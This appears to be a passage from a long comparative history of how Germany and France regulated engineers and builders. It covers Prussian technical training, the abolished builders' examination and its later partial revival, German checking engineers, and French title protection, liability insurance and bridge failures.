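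Until 1871 Germany consisted of separate states, and even after unification they kept control of education. König (2017), in *Education and Social Standing*, counts dozens of these states, each responsible for its own technical schools. A common corps would have needed a common employer and an agreed standard of training. As late as 1906 Prussia accepted diplomas only from its own technical colleges and, by special agreement, from those in Brunswick and Darmstadt. The new empire also had its own building administration, which Prussia tried to dominate.

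This explains why Germany as a whole had no corps, but Prussia was big enough to have had its own. Its state engineers shared an examination, a title and, from 1854, a uniform, but no single body managed their careers. In 1906 trainees were attached to district governments, waterway authorities or railway directorates, and the minister posted them from there.

Engineers also had less power in the German civil service. König describes it as dominated by lawyers, whose higher standing the engineers resented. The Prussian government gave its technical trainees the same rank as *Referendare*, the trainees of the legal and administrative service, but this did not guarantee them equal chances of reaching the top. French state engineers could advance within a corps that had its own senior council, while German state engineers were specialists in an administration that non-engineers usually ran.

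König points out that the division into many states had the advantage of making the schools compete, and because each government wanted its own school, Germany ended up with many of them.

### The technical colleges and the lower schools

In the 1820s and 1830s, every large and medium-sized German state founded at least one technical school, initially at trade-school level. The governments hoped the schools would help them catch up with British industry, although how much they helped is disputed. Most early students went into public service, while firms continued to promote craftsmen from their own workshops.

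Many of these schools grew into Technische Hochschulen, state technical colleges of university level. In Berlin, the Bauakademie merged in 1879 with the Gewerbeakademie, a trade academy that Beuth had founded in 1821, to form the city's Technische Hochschule. By then industry was increasingly recruiting engineers from such colleges, and around 1900 most graduates began as designers in private firms. The state's building officials no longer had their own school, so the practical training and the state examination became more important in preparing them for public service.

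The colleges also wanted the same standing as the universities, which trained lawyers, doctors and the other established professions. The right to award doctorates became the main symbol of this campaign. The colleges won that right around 1900 and full formal equality around 1920.

The colleges made their courses more theoretical as they tried to match the universities, and industrialists complained that graduates did not suit their needs. Cities, business owners and private individuals then founded more practical schools at an intermediate level, and the states later did the same. König estimates that before 1914 these schools produced about five engineers for every one from a Technische Hochschule. Germany had more than 100,000 engineers by then. If his ratio held for the whole profession, fewer than 20,000 of them had been to a Technische Hochschule. Under the 1906 rules, only people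 with a diploma from such a college could train for senior technical posts in Prussia.

After 1900 some college graduates tried to keep the title "engineer" for themselves and call everyone else a technician. They failed because industrialists valued practical experience and did not want to lower the standing of the engineers they employed. Until the states passed engineering laws in the 1970s, people could still become engineers without attending engineering school.

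### What survives today

Germany still has two tiers of engineering education, and the states still run almost all of it. The Technische Hochschulen have become technical universities, and the intermediate schools call themselves universities of applied sciences. The two tiers now produce roughly equal numbers of engineers.

The state traineeship also continued after the end of Prussia, and its modern form is the *technisches Referendariat*, in which engineering graduates work in a series of public offices to learn administration, law and management. It ends with the *Große Staatsprüfung*, the senior state examination, which qualifies them for the higher technical civil service.

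## What happened when Germany abolished its builders' examination?

Master masons and master carpenters built most private houses in nineteenth-century Prussia. Their examinations were separate from those for state building officials. A man who had not passed could work for a master but could not run his own building business. This requirement was the closest thing in Prussia to an American licence. The trade code of 1869 abolished it, and by the end of the century builders' guilds were petitioning parliament to bring it back.

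### Whom the examination covered

A regulation of 24 June 1856 set the last rules for the examination. Around 1902, Fr. Lange wrote in *Maßgebliches und Unmaßgebliches*, a column of short comments in the magazine *Die Grenzboten*, against reviving the examination. Lange implied that a man with ordinary elementary schooling could pass it. Candidates had already trained as apprentices and journeymen.

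These masters also designed most of what they built. Lange describes their work as competent but inartistic, and guided by trade custom. Engineers learned to calculate structures that no custom covered. Private builders rarely needed that skill in the 1830s, because state officials still designed the roads, bridges and waterworks.

The masters' monopoly eventually applied even to those officials. According to *Die Entwicklung des Standes der Privatarchitekten in Deutschland* (1928), a Dresden dissertation on the rise of private architects, an instruction of 1831 let state building officials run any building trade without a further examination, but a trade ordinance of 1849 took this right away. A state master builder who wanted to put up a private house then had to bring in an examined master for each trade in which he held no certificate.

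Prussia also offered private builders a higher examination to become a *Privatbaumeister*, or private master builder. Candidates first had to qualify as masters of their trade and then, under the rules of 1849, study for at least three more years. They had to meet the same standard as the state's own master builders in architecture. But the building police, who approved plans, also accepted drawings from ordinary masters, and most clients got a design from their master at no extra charge. Only 26 people passed the higher examination from 1864 to 1867, compared with 193 who passed the state's.

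Bavaria had a stricter system. By 1807 it had "civil architects" who had passed an examination, and master masons and carpenters could build only from these architects' approved plans. The architects could not employ journeymen to carry out their own designs. Bavaria thus licensed design and construction separately, but this system seems to have been short-lived and unique among the German states.

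### How the examination ended

In October 1867 the Reichstag, the parliament of the Prussian-led North German Confederation, asked for a trade code based on freedom of trade. Reichstagsprotokolle, the index to its debates, shows that a first draft lapsed the next year. A law of 8 July 1868 then declared that nobody needed proof of competence to carry on a trade. The trade code of 1869 confirmed this principle with some exceptions, which did not include builders. Lange, however, dates the end of the 1856 regulation to 1870.

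Some people proposed that a state-examined master builder should have to sign every design submitted to the building police. The 1928 dissertation describes most state architects as opposed to this, even though their own careers rested on examinations. They expected free entry to produce many weak contractors, who would know their limits and hire architects to draw their plans. The requirements of the masters' examination had already fallen so low that there were too many masters and too few foremen.

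The architects were partly right, because a profession of private architects did emerge. But it grew out of the better building tradesmen, who then competed with the officials.

After Germany abolished the builders' examination, it relied more on inspection. The building police continued to check plans and visit sites, and Lange reports that they became steadily stricter.

### Would an examination have kept out bad builders?

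Lange lists four complaints from people who wanted the examination back. They said that incompetent competitors were displacing real experts, that the country would run short of skilled masters, that technical standards were falling, and that buildings were becoming more dangerous for the people who worked on or used them.

Lange accepted the first and last complaints, but only for houses that speculators built to sell. These probably outnumbered all other new buildings in fast-growing cities but were rare in small towns and the countryside. A speculator wanted the cheapest house that would find a buyer, and Lange admitted that the work was often botched. He argued that an examination would not help, because speculators would pay examined masters a small fee to lend their names. One master could cover many sites, and if he covered twenty in a sixty-hour week, he could give each three hours.

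A licence that is easy to get is a weak guarantee of good conduct, even if the examination tests the right skills. Lange thought that people protect a privilege they have worked hard to get, so a very hard examination might have produced masters who refused to risk their certificates. But a craft examination had to stay within reach of ordinary craftsmen, and trade schools had made it easier to prepare for, so plenty of careless young men would pass and have little to lose.

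The argument is persuasive, but it also suggests a remedy, since a law can forbid name-lending directly, as North Carolina's rule on responsible charge does for engineers. Lange expected masters who abused the practice to lose their certificates eventually, but he did not consider whether the state could limit the number of sites per master or withdraw certificates sooner.

He also knew that masters had lent their names before 1870. The client then was usually a man building for himself who wanted a trusted foreman to run the job and hired a master only as a formality. The practice did little harm because the client cared whether the house was solid, but it became dangerous once the client planned to sell.

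Lange's main claim was that bad building came more from greed, unreliability and carelessness than from ignorance. He gave no figures, and these causes are hard to tell apart from ignorance, because a wall with too little cement in the mortar looks the same whether the builder was cheating or did not know better. By his own account, speculators picked contractors who hired unskilled men. An examination would at least have guaranteed that the contractor knew what good work was, though it could not have made him pay for it.

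His least convincing argument was that the state should not act as guardian to the public. He wrote that an unsure client could go to a guild master, and that the state should support voluntary examinations so that there were enough masters to choose from. That may be adequate for somebody who commissions a house, but the buyer of a finished house cannot see the foundations, and tenants and building workers don't choose the contractor at all.

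Lange dismissed the complaints about skill by pointing to the buildings of the previous thirty years, many of them excellent. University-level architects now led private building, and he thought they knew far more than the old masters. This is good evidence that the best work had improved after abolition, but it shows little about the worst work, which worried the examination's supporters. The architects also owed their training to the technical colleges, not to the end of the examination.

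Accident figures could in principle settle the complaint about danger, but Lange offered none. A simple count would not be enough, because German cities were growing quickly and more building means more accidents even if each site is as safe as before. A fair comparison would need accidents per worker or per building, before and after 1869, with speculative houses counted separately. Without those rates, neither side could show that abolition had made building more or less safe.

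### Did official checks make matters worse?

Lange opposed stricter inspection even more firmly than he opposed the examination. He thought the police checks themselves encouraged bad work, though he admitted that this sounded unlikely.

He reasoned that once the police had approved the plans and inspected the site, the owner was safe from the authorities and could push the contractor's price as low as possible. The contractor then used poor materials and careless workers to carry out a design that the police had certified as sound. If somebody got hurt, the owner pleaded that he was no expert, blamed the police and called for more inspection. He concluded that to prevent every fault, the police would have to put an official in permanent charge of each site.

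There is something in this, because an approved plan says nothing about the quality of the bricks. But the trouble Lange describes comes from the rules on blame and not from the checks. Parliament could have kept the checks and also made owners answer for choosing a contractor they knew to be unfit. Fewer checks would have removed the owner's excuse, but they would also have let more mistakes in the design through. (Later German practice added independent checks of the structural calculations.)

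His other objection was that inspection slowed progress. Some new forms of construction were safe only when experts built them. Since the police could not count on builders being experts, they had to forbid these methods to everyone. The codes also required small houses to have expensive precautions that made sense only for large tenements.

This is probably his best criticism of inspection, but it weakens his case against examining builders. If the police had known which contractors could handle a difficult method, they could have let those contractors use it and refused the rest. A general examination at the 1856 level would not have identified them, but a specialised one might have.

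Lange preferred to leave accidents to the criminal courts. He conceded that the existing offence, section 330 of the penal code, did not deter bad builders, because technical faults were difficult to prove to a judge who was not an expert. He therefore wanted a quick procedure before a court that included expert lay judges, though even such a court would have acted only after the damage was done.

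### The campaign in the Reichstag

Pressure to restore the examination came largely from builders. Reichstagsprotokolle's *Baugewerbe* records petitions in the 1897–98 session from a guild in Silesia and from the national association of builders' guilds in Berlin. In 1902 the chamber of commerce in Liegnitz, also in Silesia, sent another. The petitions committee recommended that the government act on it, but Reichstagsprotokolle shows that the full Reichstag twice failed to consider it that year, because it dropped the item from the agenda or lacked a quorum.

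Members of the Catholic Centre Party then moved for a bill that would have required proof of competence from anyone running a building business, but Reichstagsprotokolle's *Baugewerbe* lists the motion as unfinished. Matthias Erzberger, one of the members who proposed it, also asked the Reichstag to send the builders' petitions to the chancellor for action.

For the other crafts, Erzberger asked for less. Anyone could still open a workshop, but only a master could train apprentices. This was the "small" certificate of competence, whereas the "great" one would have required anyone running a business to pass the master's examination. The small certificate partly answered people who thought like Lange. If the country was in danger of running out of skilled masters, a rule about who could train apprentices would address that without restricting who could open a workshop.

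By the debates of 1904 and 1905, opinion had shifted towards the rule on apprentices. *Handwerkerschutz*, an account that favours the craftsmen, reports that in 1897 the National Liberals would rather have lost an entire bill than accept the rule, but by 1905 they were ready to vote for it. The liberal trade associations had changed their minds in 1904, at a meeting in Strasbourg. *Handwerkerschutz* attributes the new majority to the craftsmen's unity.

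On 28 February 1905 Count Posadowsky, the state secretary for the interior, told the Reichstag that most craftsmen opposed the great certificate and that every German state government rejected it. But he promised an amendment to the trade code to tackle the abuses in building as far as economic interests allowed. On 24 May the Reichstag adopted Erzberger's motions, so the builders' petitions went to the chancellor with its support.

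### The power to ban unreliable builders

The government's amendment became the law of 7 January 1907, which left the building trade open to everyone but required the authorities to close the businesses of builders who proved unfit. *Schlusser's Bau- und Feuerpolizeiliche Vorschriften in Baden* (1924) contains the text of the law and the state of Baden's instructions to its officials.

From 1 April 1907, new building contractors and site managers had to notify the authorities when they started business. The authorities had to ban a builder from the trade if facts showed that he was unreliable, but they first had to hear experts whom the administration had appointed in advance. For craft businesses, the administration consulted the local chamber of crafts on these appointments. A banned builder had to wait at least a year before asking to start again.

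The law also let local authorities bar a particular person from a single project, but only if the building needed more than the usual experience or training and the facts showed that he was too unreliable for it. He had two weeks to object, and the authority was supposed to decide within three weeks of his objection, again after hearing experts. The ban stayed in force in the meantime.

Examinations still mattered, but only as a defence against charges of inadequate training, and they gave no protection against a charge of dishonesty. The authorities could not allege a lack of theoretical training against graduate engineers or anyone who had passed a state building examination or finished a recognised building school. Nor could they allege a lack of practical or theoretical training against a contractor who had passed the master's examination as a mason, carpenter or stonemason.

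The law therefore came close to Lange's view that character mattered more than knowledge, but it gave the administration a power he had wanted to leave to the courts. Baden told its officials that unreliability could be technical, moral or financial. In 1911 it added that a builder should count as unreliable if he deliberately misused money meant for construction or failed to keep the required accounts of it. Officials were to consult specialists, if necessary, on iron structures, reinforced concrete and factory chimneys.

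The evidence needed to ban a builder is often a badly built house, so Baden tried to gather evidence earlier. When a builder moved to a place with more than 4,000 inhabitants, the local police had to ask about him in his birthplace and his last town. The ministry also told officials to pay special attention to reports from craftsmen, because it thought the law would fail without the craftsmen's help. This was sensible, since other builders were likely to notice bad work first, but they could also use a report to get rid of a competitor. The requirement to hear the building inspectorate in every case gave some protection against this.

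Unlike Lange, parliament favored inspection. Reichstagsprotokolle's *Baugewerbe* shows that parliament, when it dealt with the bill, also adopted a resolution calling for enough special building inspectors and for elected workers' representatives to take part in inspections. The same source shows that Centre Party members repeated the demand in the 1907–09 session, so the government had presumably not met it.

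The campaign for a compulsory examination also continued. Parliament passed a law on the small certificate, which Handwerkskammer Reutlingen, a regional chamber of crafts, describes as the first goal of the national organisation of chambers from 1900. Reichstagsprotokolle's *Befähigungsnachweis* records that members were already debating the law's effects in the 1909–11 session, while the demand for the great certificate went on.

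### The compulsory certificate returns

The craftsmen got the great certificate in 1935, under the Nazi government. From then on, running a craft business in any trade required a master's certificate. Owners without one were supposed to take the examination late, but the authorities granted many exemptions.

*Staat und Verbände als Gestalter der Mittelstandspolitik*, a historical study of German policy towards small business, treats this as an old demand of the craftsmen rather than a Nazi idea. The government agreed because it wanted to raise the performance of small firms and control where labour and materials went.

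Events after the war support the suspicion that restrictions on entry serve those already in the trade. For a few years, anyone starting a craft business also had to show that the economy needed it. The chambers usually followed the guilds' opinion on this, and the guilds liked to use the test to keep competitors out. This evidence concerns the test of need, not the master's examination, but the same organisations also wanted to limit exemptions from the examination.

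In 1948 the main West German parties agreed to drop the test of need and keep the examination. The Social Democrats believed examinations raised the quality of work, even though refugees from the east complained that the certificate hindered their careers. American officials wanted full freedom of trade, and the occupying powers vetoed the law. But the certificate survived, and in 1982 the West German government still described it as the normal requirement for running a business in any of the listed crafts.

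So Germany eventually returned to something like the licence of 1856, but it applied to craft firms and did not cover engineering as such. Graduates in architecture or civil engineering could run a craft building firm without the master's examination if they had suitable craft training or three years of relevant practical work.

### A title without a right to practise

The trade code of 1869 had opened builders' titles as well as their trades, so for a short time anyone could call himself a master mason. Parliament later reserved the craft titles for qualified people, and unqualified builders began to call themselves *Baugewerksmeister*, or master of the building trades. A 1908 law stopped that too. According to the 1928 dissertation, many of them then became "architects", which was still an unprotected title. Protecting one title at a time mostly led unqualified builders to adopt another.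 The dissertation was written in support of private architects, who had reason to resent the newcomers.

The title *Baumeister*, or master builder, had a similar history. It was at first a title for state officials, and later anyone could use it. The law of 1908 left the states to decide who could use it, and a few, including Saxony and Baden, made rules, which differed.

A national regulation of 1 April 1931 settled who could use the title *Baumeister*. Technical college graduates in building or civil engineering could use it after two years of practice. Others had to pass a *Baumeister* examination, for which they normally needed a course at an engineering school and several years of practical work. Passing gave them the title but no new right to design buildings or run a building firm.

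By the 1970s hardly anyone wanted to take the builders' examination. About 70 candidates took it from 1971 to 1976, roughly twelve a year in the whole of West Germany, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Wiedereinführung der Baumeisterverordnung* (1982), the federal government's reply to questions from conservative members of parliament. Baden-Württemberg had held no examination for decades. By then the states had protected the titles "engineer" and "architect", which the same people could use and the public knew better. The *Privatbaumeister* of the 1860s had faced much the same problem, because few people take a demanding examination if they can do the same work without it.

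The government abolished the regulation on 2 April 1979, with the unanimous consent of the states. Architects, most engineers' associations and the building workers' union agreed. The national craft and building-trade associations objected. They admitted that graduates had lost interest, but suggested opening the title to experienced master craftsmen instead. The government replied that this would create another examination that conferred no rights. It added that craftsmen who wanted an unlimited right to submit building plans would have to ask the states, which controlled that right.

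The conservative members pointed out that organ builders and well builders were also few, yet nobody proposed to abolish their qualifications. The government answered that the state had to offer these craftsmen the master's examination, however few applied, because they needed it to run their own businesses, whereas nobody needed to be a *Baumeister* to build.

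## What limits and checks engineers outside state service?

An engineer in France or Germany can do most private work without a licence. Both countries protect engineers' titles, which is the best-known limit but does the least to control the work. Both also let only certain people submit plans for a building permit. Germany has specially recognised engineers check the calculations for many structures, while France makes builders pay for serious defects and insure themselves in advance.

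### The French diploma

French state engineers had little need of a diploma. Godelier (2020), in *Le diplôme d'ingénieur*, points out that graduates of the École Polytechnique mostly went into the army or the state corps, so they did not have to compete for jobs on an open market. Graduates of the École Centrale des arts et manufactures, which opened in 1829 to train engineers for industry, did have to compete. From the start, the school awarded a diploma by which employers could identify its graduates as engineers, and other schools gradually copied it.

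By the early 1930s some of these diplomas were worth very little. According to Grelon's *La reconnaissance des ingénieurs autodidactes par la loi* (2025), engineers' unions and alumni associations complained about commercial outfits that awarded them after a few months. The economic crisis intensified the complaints, and a law of 10 July 1934 protected the graduates.

The *Loi sur les conditions de délivrance et usage du titre d'ingénieur diplômé* (Ministère de l'Éducation nationale, 1934) protects only the phrase *ingénieur diplômé*. People who use it to describe themselves must immediately add a title that the state has created or recognised, or that a school has registered. Anyone may use the word *ingénieur* alone, so a self-taught designer can print it on a business card.

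The law created the Commission des titres d'ingénieur to decide which private schools' diplomas counted. Teachers chosen by the minister held half the seats, and employers' nominees and engineers' associations held a quarter each. The commission could approve or reject a private school only after an inspector had reported on its teaching. The school could read the report, argue against it and appeal within two months. Before withdrawing approval, the commission had to warn the school and find, at a second inspection a year later, that the warning had not worked.

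The law accepted the titles of the state's own schools without any such review. It also automatically recognised private schools whose courses state engineers or student engineers were attending, so it treated their attendance as proof of quality. Vinther-Jørgensen, Lache and colleagues (2024) report in *ENQA Targeted Review*, a European assessment of the commission, that it has had to evaluate new public programmes only since 1984 and has periodically reviewed all engineering programmes since 1997. The established state schools thus went more than sixty years without the outside review that private schools faced from the start.

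The commission now has 32 members, in the same proportions as in 1934. It looks at how a school is run, what it teaches, whom it admits, how it works with firms and what jobs its graduates find. It does not examine individual engineers.

Accrediting schools did nothing for people who had learned on the job. Grelon cites an estimate that in 1934 about half of the roughly 60,000 working engineers had no engineering title, although their firms gave them engineers' responsibilities. Article 8 of the law therefore let self-taught technicians with five years of industrial practice take an examination at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers, a state institution known for its evening classes. From 1936 candidates submitted a written account of their engineering work and defended it before a jury. They also took a written theory test, answered oral questions and did laboratory work.

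This route still exists. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Comment devenir ingénieur diplômé par l'État* (2026) requires at least five years in a post at engineer level, with payslips and an organisation chart as evidence. A jury of teachers and practising engineers interviews the candidate, who then has about six months to write a thesis on a real project before defending it, normally in public. A national jury makes the final decision.

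The procedure resembles the American one, except that French candidates must already have been doing the work for five years, while Americans have to pass before they may do certain work at all.

An agreement between France and Québec, which licenses its engineers, shows roughly how much more a licence requires than a title. Under Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec's *Refonte administrative de l'arrangement en vue de la reconnaissance mutuelle des qualifications* (2020), a Québec engineer with a recognised local degree may use the title *ingénieur diplômé* in France without further tests. A French engineer who wants to practise in Québec must take up to 30 hours of instruction in professional law and ethics, pass an examination and complete two years of supervised practice. Earlier experience can shorten or replace the two years. According to the agreement, French engineers also learn to work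 on their own after their diploma, but no French authority supervises or certifies this stage.

### The German title

In Germany, graduates of the Technische Hochschulen tried to reserve the plain title *Ingenieur* for themselves, but industrialists defeated the attempt. The Verein Deutscher Ingenieure (VDI) was also unlikely to support them. König notes that the graduates were a minority of its members and that most supporters of the intermediate schools belonged to it, so a campaign against those schools' engineers would probably have split the association.

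The title *Ingenieur* (engineer) gained legal protection in the mid-1960s, according to the professional magazine Deutsches Ingenieurblatt, and the German states had their own engineering laws from the 1970s. Bayerischer Landtag's *Gesetz zum Schutze der Berufsbezeichnung „Ingenieur“ und „Ingenieurin“* (1970) covers the word alone or in a compound, including *Bauingenieur* (civil engineer). Under Ministerium des Innern des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Gesetz zum Schutze der Berufsbezeichnung Ingenieur/Ingenieurin* (2004), people qualify for the title mainly through at least three years of study in a technical or scientific subject, but the authority can also confer it on others.

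Germany therefore reserves more than France does but requires less education. The French government told the Assemblée nationale that the French title stands for five years of higher education. As worded, the North Rhine-Westphalian law would let someone use the title of engineer after three years of studying chemistry.

The German chambers of engineers, the profession's official bodies in each state, consider this too lax. Deutsches Ingenieurblatt explains that bachelor's and master's degrees have largely replaced the old *Diplom-Ingenieur* and that the state no longer approves the content of courses. Bayerische Ingenieurekammer-Bau's *Die Ingenieure* calls the lack of content requirements for the title a serious defect. The chambers want a first degree to include at least six semesters of theory and to consist mainly of mathematics, computing, science and technology. Established engineers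 have an interest in making the title scarcer, but the chambers have a point, because the law mostly counts years of study, which do not show whether a course is good.

### Who may submit building plans?

The German states' building codes generally let only architects and chamber-listed engineers submit permit plans for most buildings, so the title of engineer alone is not enough. To be listed, an engineer normally needs a suitable degree and some practical experience, but no further examination. The codes are less strict for small houses, and many states also let master masons and carpenters submit plans for them.

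In France, someone who applies for a building permit must normally have a registered architect draw up the architectural design, with exceptions mainly for people who build small houses for themselves. No engineering diploma confers the right to do this. An engineer may calculate the whole frame of an office tower, but an architect must sign the design submitted to the authority.

Both rules keep some unqualified people out of building design. They are of limited use against structural mistakes, because the person who signs the plans need not have done the calculations, and neither rule requires anyone else to check those calculations.

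### The German checking engineer

Baden's officials could already call in specialists for difficult structures, and Prussia made such help permanent in the 1920s and early 1930s. A finance ministry file, Geheimes Staatsarchiv Preußischer Kulturbesitz's *Errichtung von Prüfungsstellen für statische Berechnungen* (1926), covers the creation of offices to check structural calculations between 1926 and 1930. Another of the archive's files, *Staatliche Prüfungsstelle für statische Berechnungen in Berlin* (1932), contains a budget request for a state checking office in the capital. Prussia probably wanted these offices because few local building authorities employed anyone who could follow the calculations for a concrete frame.

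A committee for checking engineers was also meeting by 1939, according to the archive's *Ausschuß für Prüfingenieure für Statik. Sitzungen* (1939). Bavaria still has both state checking offices and private checking engineers.

**Recognition and examination.** The Bavarian interior ministry's *Verordnung über die Prüfingenieure, Prüfämter und Prüfsachverständigen im Bauwesen* (2007) requires candidates to have a degree in civil engineering and ten years of relevant work, including at least five years preparing structural calculations and at least one in technical site management. They must also have worked independently for two years, or as full-time professors. Candidates must have shown above-average ability as engineers, whereas an American licence requires only competence.

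The ministry appoints a committee of at least six people to assess the candidates. It should include a professor for each of the three fields (concrete and masonry, metal, and timber), an official, someone from the building industry or private practice, and a member proposed by the checking engineers' association. The committee can set written and oral tests. A candidate who fails may try twice more, and failures in other German states count towards the limit.

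The association's seat on the committee justifies some suspicion, because established checkers lose work to newcomers and the craft guilds used a similar position to keep competitors out after the war. But the seat is only one of at least six, and the committee has to give reasons for its decisions.

Berlin's procedure for recognising structural checking engineers is slow. According to Service-Portal Berlin's *Anerkennung als Prüfingenieur/in für Standsicherheit beantragen* (2026), the authority usually accepts applications every two years and then takes a year and a half to two years to decide. An engineer who just misses a round may have to wait almost four years. Candidates list their calculations from the past ten years, describe six difficult projects and sit a written examination. Successful candidates pay €1,400 to €2,800 in total. Other states' rules are probably similar, because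 the state building ministers share a template, Bauministerkonferenz's *Muster-Verordnung über die Prüfingenieure und Prüfsachverständigen nach § 85 Abs. 2 MBO* (2012).

In Bavaria, recognition ends at age 70, or earlier if the engineer's insurance lapses. The ministry can also withdraw it from engineers who seriously or repeatedly neglect their duties, or who take on more work than they can do properly.

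Checking engineers may not check projects their own office has worked on, or have commercial interests in production, trade or supply that are connected with their work. They do design other buildings. Hennecke (2021), a vice-president of the checking engineers' national association, considers this an advantage in *Vier-Augen-Prinzip erhöht die Sicherheit am Bau* because it keeps them in touch with practice. However, it also means that two rivals may check each other's designs. Each then has a reason to be lenient with the other, and the rules address this only if somebody can show bias in a particular case.

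The building authority appoints the checking engineer, so the designer cannot pick a friendly one. Bavaria also has a private version of the role, the *Prüfsachverständiger* (checking expert), whom the owner hires to certify that a design meets the rules. Structural checking engineers can normally act in both roles.

The regulation makes it harder for an owner to find a lenient expert. The expert does not have to follow the owner's instructions and must tell the authority at once if the design or construction does not qualify for a certificate. The owner also cannot change experts for the construction stage without a serious reason, such as the first expert's death or long illness. But the owner still chooses the first expert, so appointment by the authority is the better safeguard.

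Fees depend on the value of the building and the difficulty of its structure, and the regulation forbids discounts. If the fee for checking a set of calculations is €10,000, checking the drawings adds €5,000, and each further identical building in the same order adds €1,500. Checkers therefore cannot win work by offering a cheaper, more superficial check. They can still earn more per hour by hurrying, because the fee usually stays the same however long they take.

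The checker also has to confirm on site that the contractor follows the calculations, although spot checks are enough. This partly answers Lange's complaint that contractors built approved designs badly. Occasional visits will not catch every weak batch of concrete, but the checker knows which beams carry the most load.

**Liability.** For each incident, Bavarian checkers must have insurance of at least €500,000 for injuries and another €500,000 for property damage and financial losses. The collapse of a large building could easily cost more. But checking engineers exercise a public power, and under the German constitution the state is generally liable for mistakes made in using it. Someone injured because a checking engineer missed an error would therefore normally claim against the public authority. A checking expert works for the owner under a private contract and does not have this protection.

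The checking engineers' own work also has to be checked. When Baden-Württemberg set up a central office for structural engineering in 1956, it took most of the office's duties from an ordinance of 1942. Landesstelle für Bautechnik's *Wir über uns* quotes the list of duties, which includes supervising the checking engineers by repeating some of their checks. The office also gave opinions on building accidents, collected experience from structural engineering and proposed to the ministry how to use it. Collecting and applying this experience may have been the most valuable duty, because an office that sees many buildings and knows which ones failed is more likely than a single checker to notice a mistake in a shared rule.

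Builders often regard the checks as an obstacle. Hennecke says construction commonly starts before the design is complete, so a check can hold up a site where workers and materials are waiting. He thinks the delay is worth it, and reports that after serious accidents, countries that had deregulated building have come to Germany to ask how its system works. He gives no figures on the errors checkers catch, though these would be the best evidence for his case.

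### French liability, insurance and technical control

France relies more on making builders pay for defects. For ten years after the owner accepts a building, the Civil Code makes the architects, engineers and contractors who contracted with the owner liable for defects that threaten the building's solidity or make it unfit for its purpose. The owner and later buyers can claim without proving fault.

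These rules deal with two problems that Lange left largely unsolved in Germany: a builder's fault is hard to prove in court, and buyers of finished houses are in a weak position.

French law makes insurance compulsory because a claim against a bankrupt firm is worth little. Builders must insure their own liability, and the owner must take out a separate policy that pays for repairs without waiting for a court to decide who was responsible. The owner's insurer then recovers the money from the builders' insurers.

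Insurers have good reason to ask about an engineer's training, experience and past claims, and a bad record makes cover expensive. But they cannot exclude an engineer entirely, because a firm refused cover can ask a public body to set the terms.

Insurance probably works better against common defects than against rare disasters. If one roof in fifty leaks, insurers soon learn which firms build leaky roofs. But a designer whose methods cause one collapse in ten thousand buildings may retire with a perfect record. Compulsory insurance also leaves out most roads, bridges and ports, the works the Corps des Ponts was best known for.

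The owner must therefore also hire a *contrôleur technique*, or technical controller, for tall buildings, many buildings open to the public, and structures with unusual spans or foundations. The controller reviews the design and construction for risks and needs state approval to do so.

French law bars controllers from designing or building anything. They therefore have no rivals among the designers to appease, but they also lack the regular design practice that Hennecke values. They are also weaker than German checking engineers because the owner chooses and pays them, and they can only give an opinion. That opinion still carries some weight, because an owner who ignores a warning can expect the insurer to question the decision.

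### Are these rules licences under another name?

Judged by what they stop an outsider from doing, only some of these rules come close to a licence.

| Rule | What an outsider may not do | Who decides | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ingénieur diplômé* (France) | Use the phrase | An accredited school, or the national jury | Title protection |
| *Ingenieur* (Germany) | Use the word | The school, or a state authority | Title protection |
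| Submitting plans (Germany) | Submit plans for most buildings | The chamber that keeps the list | Licence for one task |
| Checking engineer (Germany) | Check structures for the building authority | The state, after an examination | Licence for one task |
| Compulsory insurance (France) | Do the building work it covers without a policy | The insurer, within limits | Financial condition |
| Technical controller (France) | Carry out the compulsory review | The state | Licence for one task |

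The two titles are not licences. The right to submit plans is a licence, but a qualified civil engineer can get it easily. The checking engineer's recognition functions as a licence, though it is not called one, and FIM-Portal lists Brandenburg's version under licences, permits and authorisations. This recognition is considerably harder to get than the American licence because it requires ten years of experience instead of about four and allows only three attempts at the examination.

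Germany thus applies its strictest test to the person who checks the calculations and a much lighter one to the designer. Nebraska's condition that practitioners work without close supervision can justify this, since a structural designer whose calculations go to a checking engineer does not meet it. The arrangement also needs far fewer highly qualified people than a system that examines every designer. But it protects only the structures that must be checked, and an engineer whose work does not need a check may never face an examination after leaving university.

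French insurance is harder to call a licence. An insurer affects who can afford to practise, but it judges the likely cost of claims and usually insures a firm rather than an individual engineer. Unlike an American licensing board, it cannot forbid a dangerous engineer to practise. Such an engineer can keep working in France as long as the firm can pay the premium. The same is true in Germany, where the engineer can keep designing as long as the checkers send back the bad calculations.

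## Did disasters push France or Germany towards licensing?

In the United States, some licensing laws came soon after disasters. In March 1928 the St Francis dam near Los Angeles collapsed and killed more than 400 people. Its designer, William Mulholland, was a largely self-taught engineer, and the next year California began to license civil engineers. Texas passed its licensing law in 1937, a few months after a gas explosion at a school in New London killed about 300 children and teachers. But Wyoming had passed the first law in 1907 without such a disaster, mostly because unqualified people were drawing unreliable maps to claim water rights.

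France and Germany also had serious engineering failures, which makes it possible to test whether a disaster was enough to bring about licensing. Six of the best known happened between 1826 and 2024, and four of them killed people.

### Two suspension bridges

Claude-Louis Navier, a member of the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées who taught at its school, helped found the theory engineers use to calculate the forces in a structure. In the early 1820s he designed a single-span suspension bridge over the Seine, opposite the Hôtel des Invalides in Paris. A private company paid for it, and construction began in 1824. The contractor could not change the plans without approval, and Navier had added no safety margin to his calculations.

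In September 1826, when the bridge was nearly finished, the masonry that held the ends of the chains cracked and shifted. A burst water pipe then soaked the ground around the masonry. Other corps engineers thought they could repair the damage, but the city was hostile and the company gave up. Workers dismantled the bridge before it opened, so the failure caused financial losses but no deaths. Navier's career continued, and the state set no new conditions for bridge designers. A licensing examination would not have kept him out anyway, since it would have tested the theory he taught.

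Joseph Chaley, by contrast, had been an army medical officer before he took up bridges, and he worked for private clients. Between 1836 and 1839 he and a partner, Bordillon, built the Basse-Chaîne bridge at Angers, in western France. It had a span of 102 metres and hung from two wire cables.

On 16 April 1850 a battalion of soldiers marched onto this bridge in a thunderstorm, as the wind rocked the deck. Two other battalions of the regiment had crossed safely that day. The officers had told the men to break step, but the men probably fell into the deck's rhythm as they tried to keep their balance. A cable gave way at its anchorage, and more than 200 people died. The prefect appointed a commission of inquiry, which found that the wires had rusted unseen inside the masonry of the anchorages.

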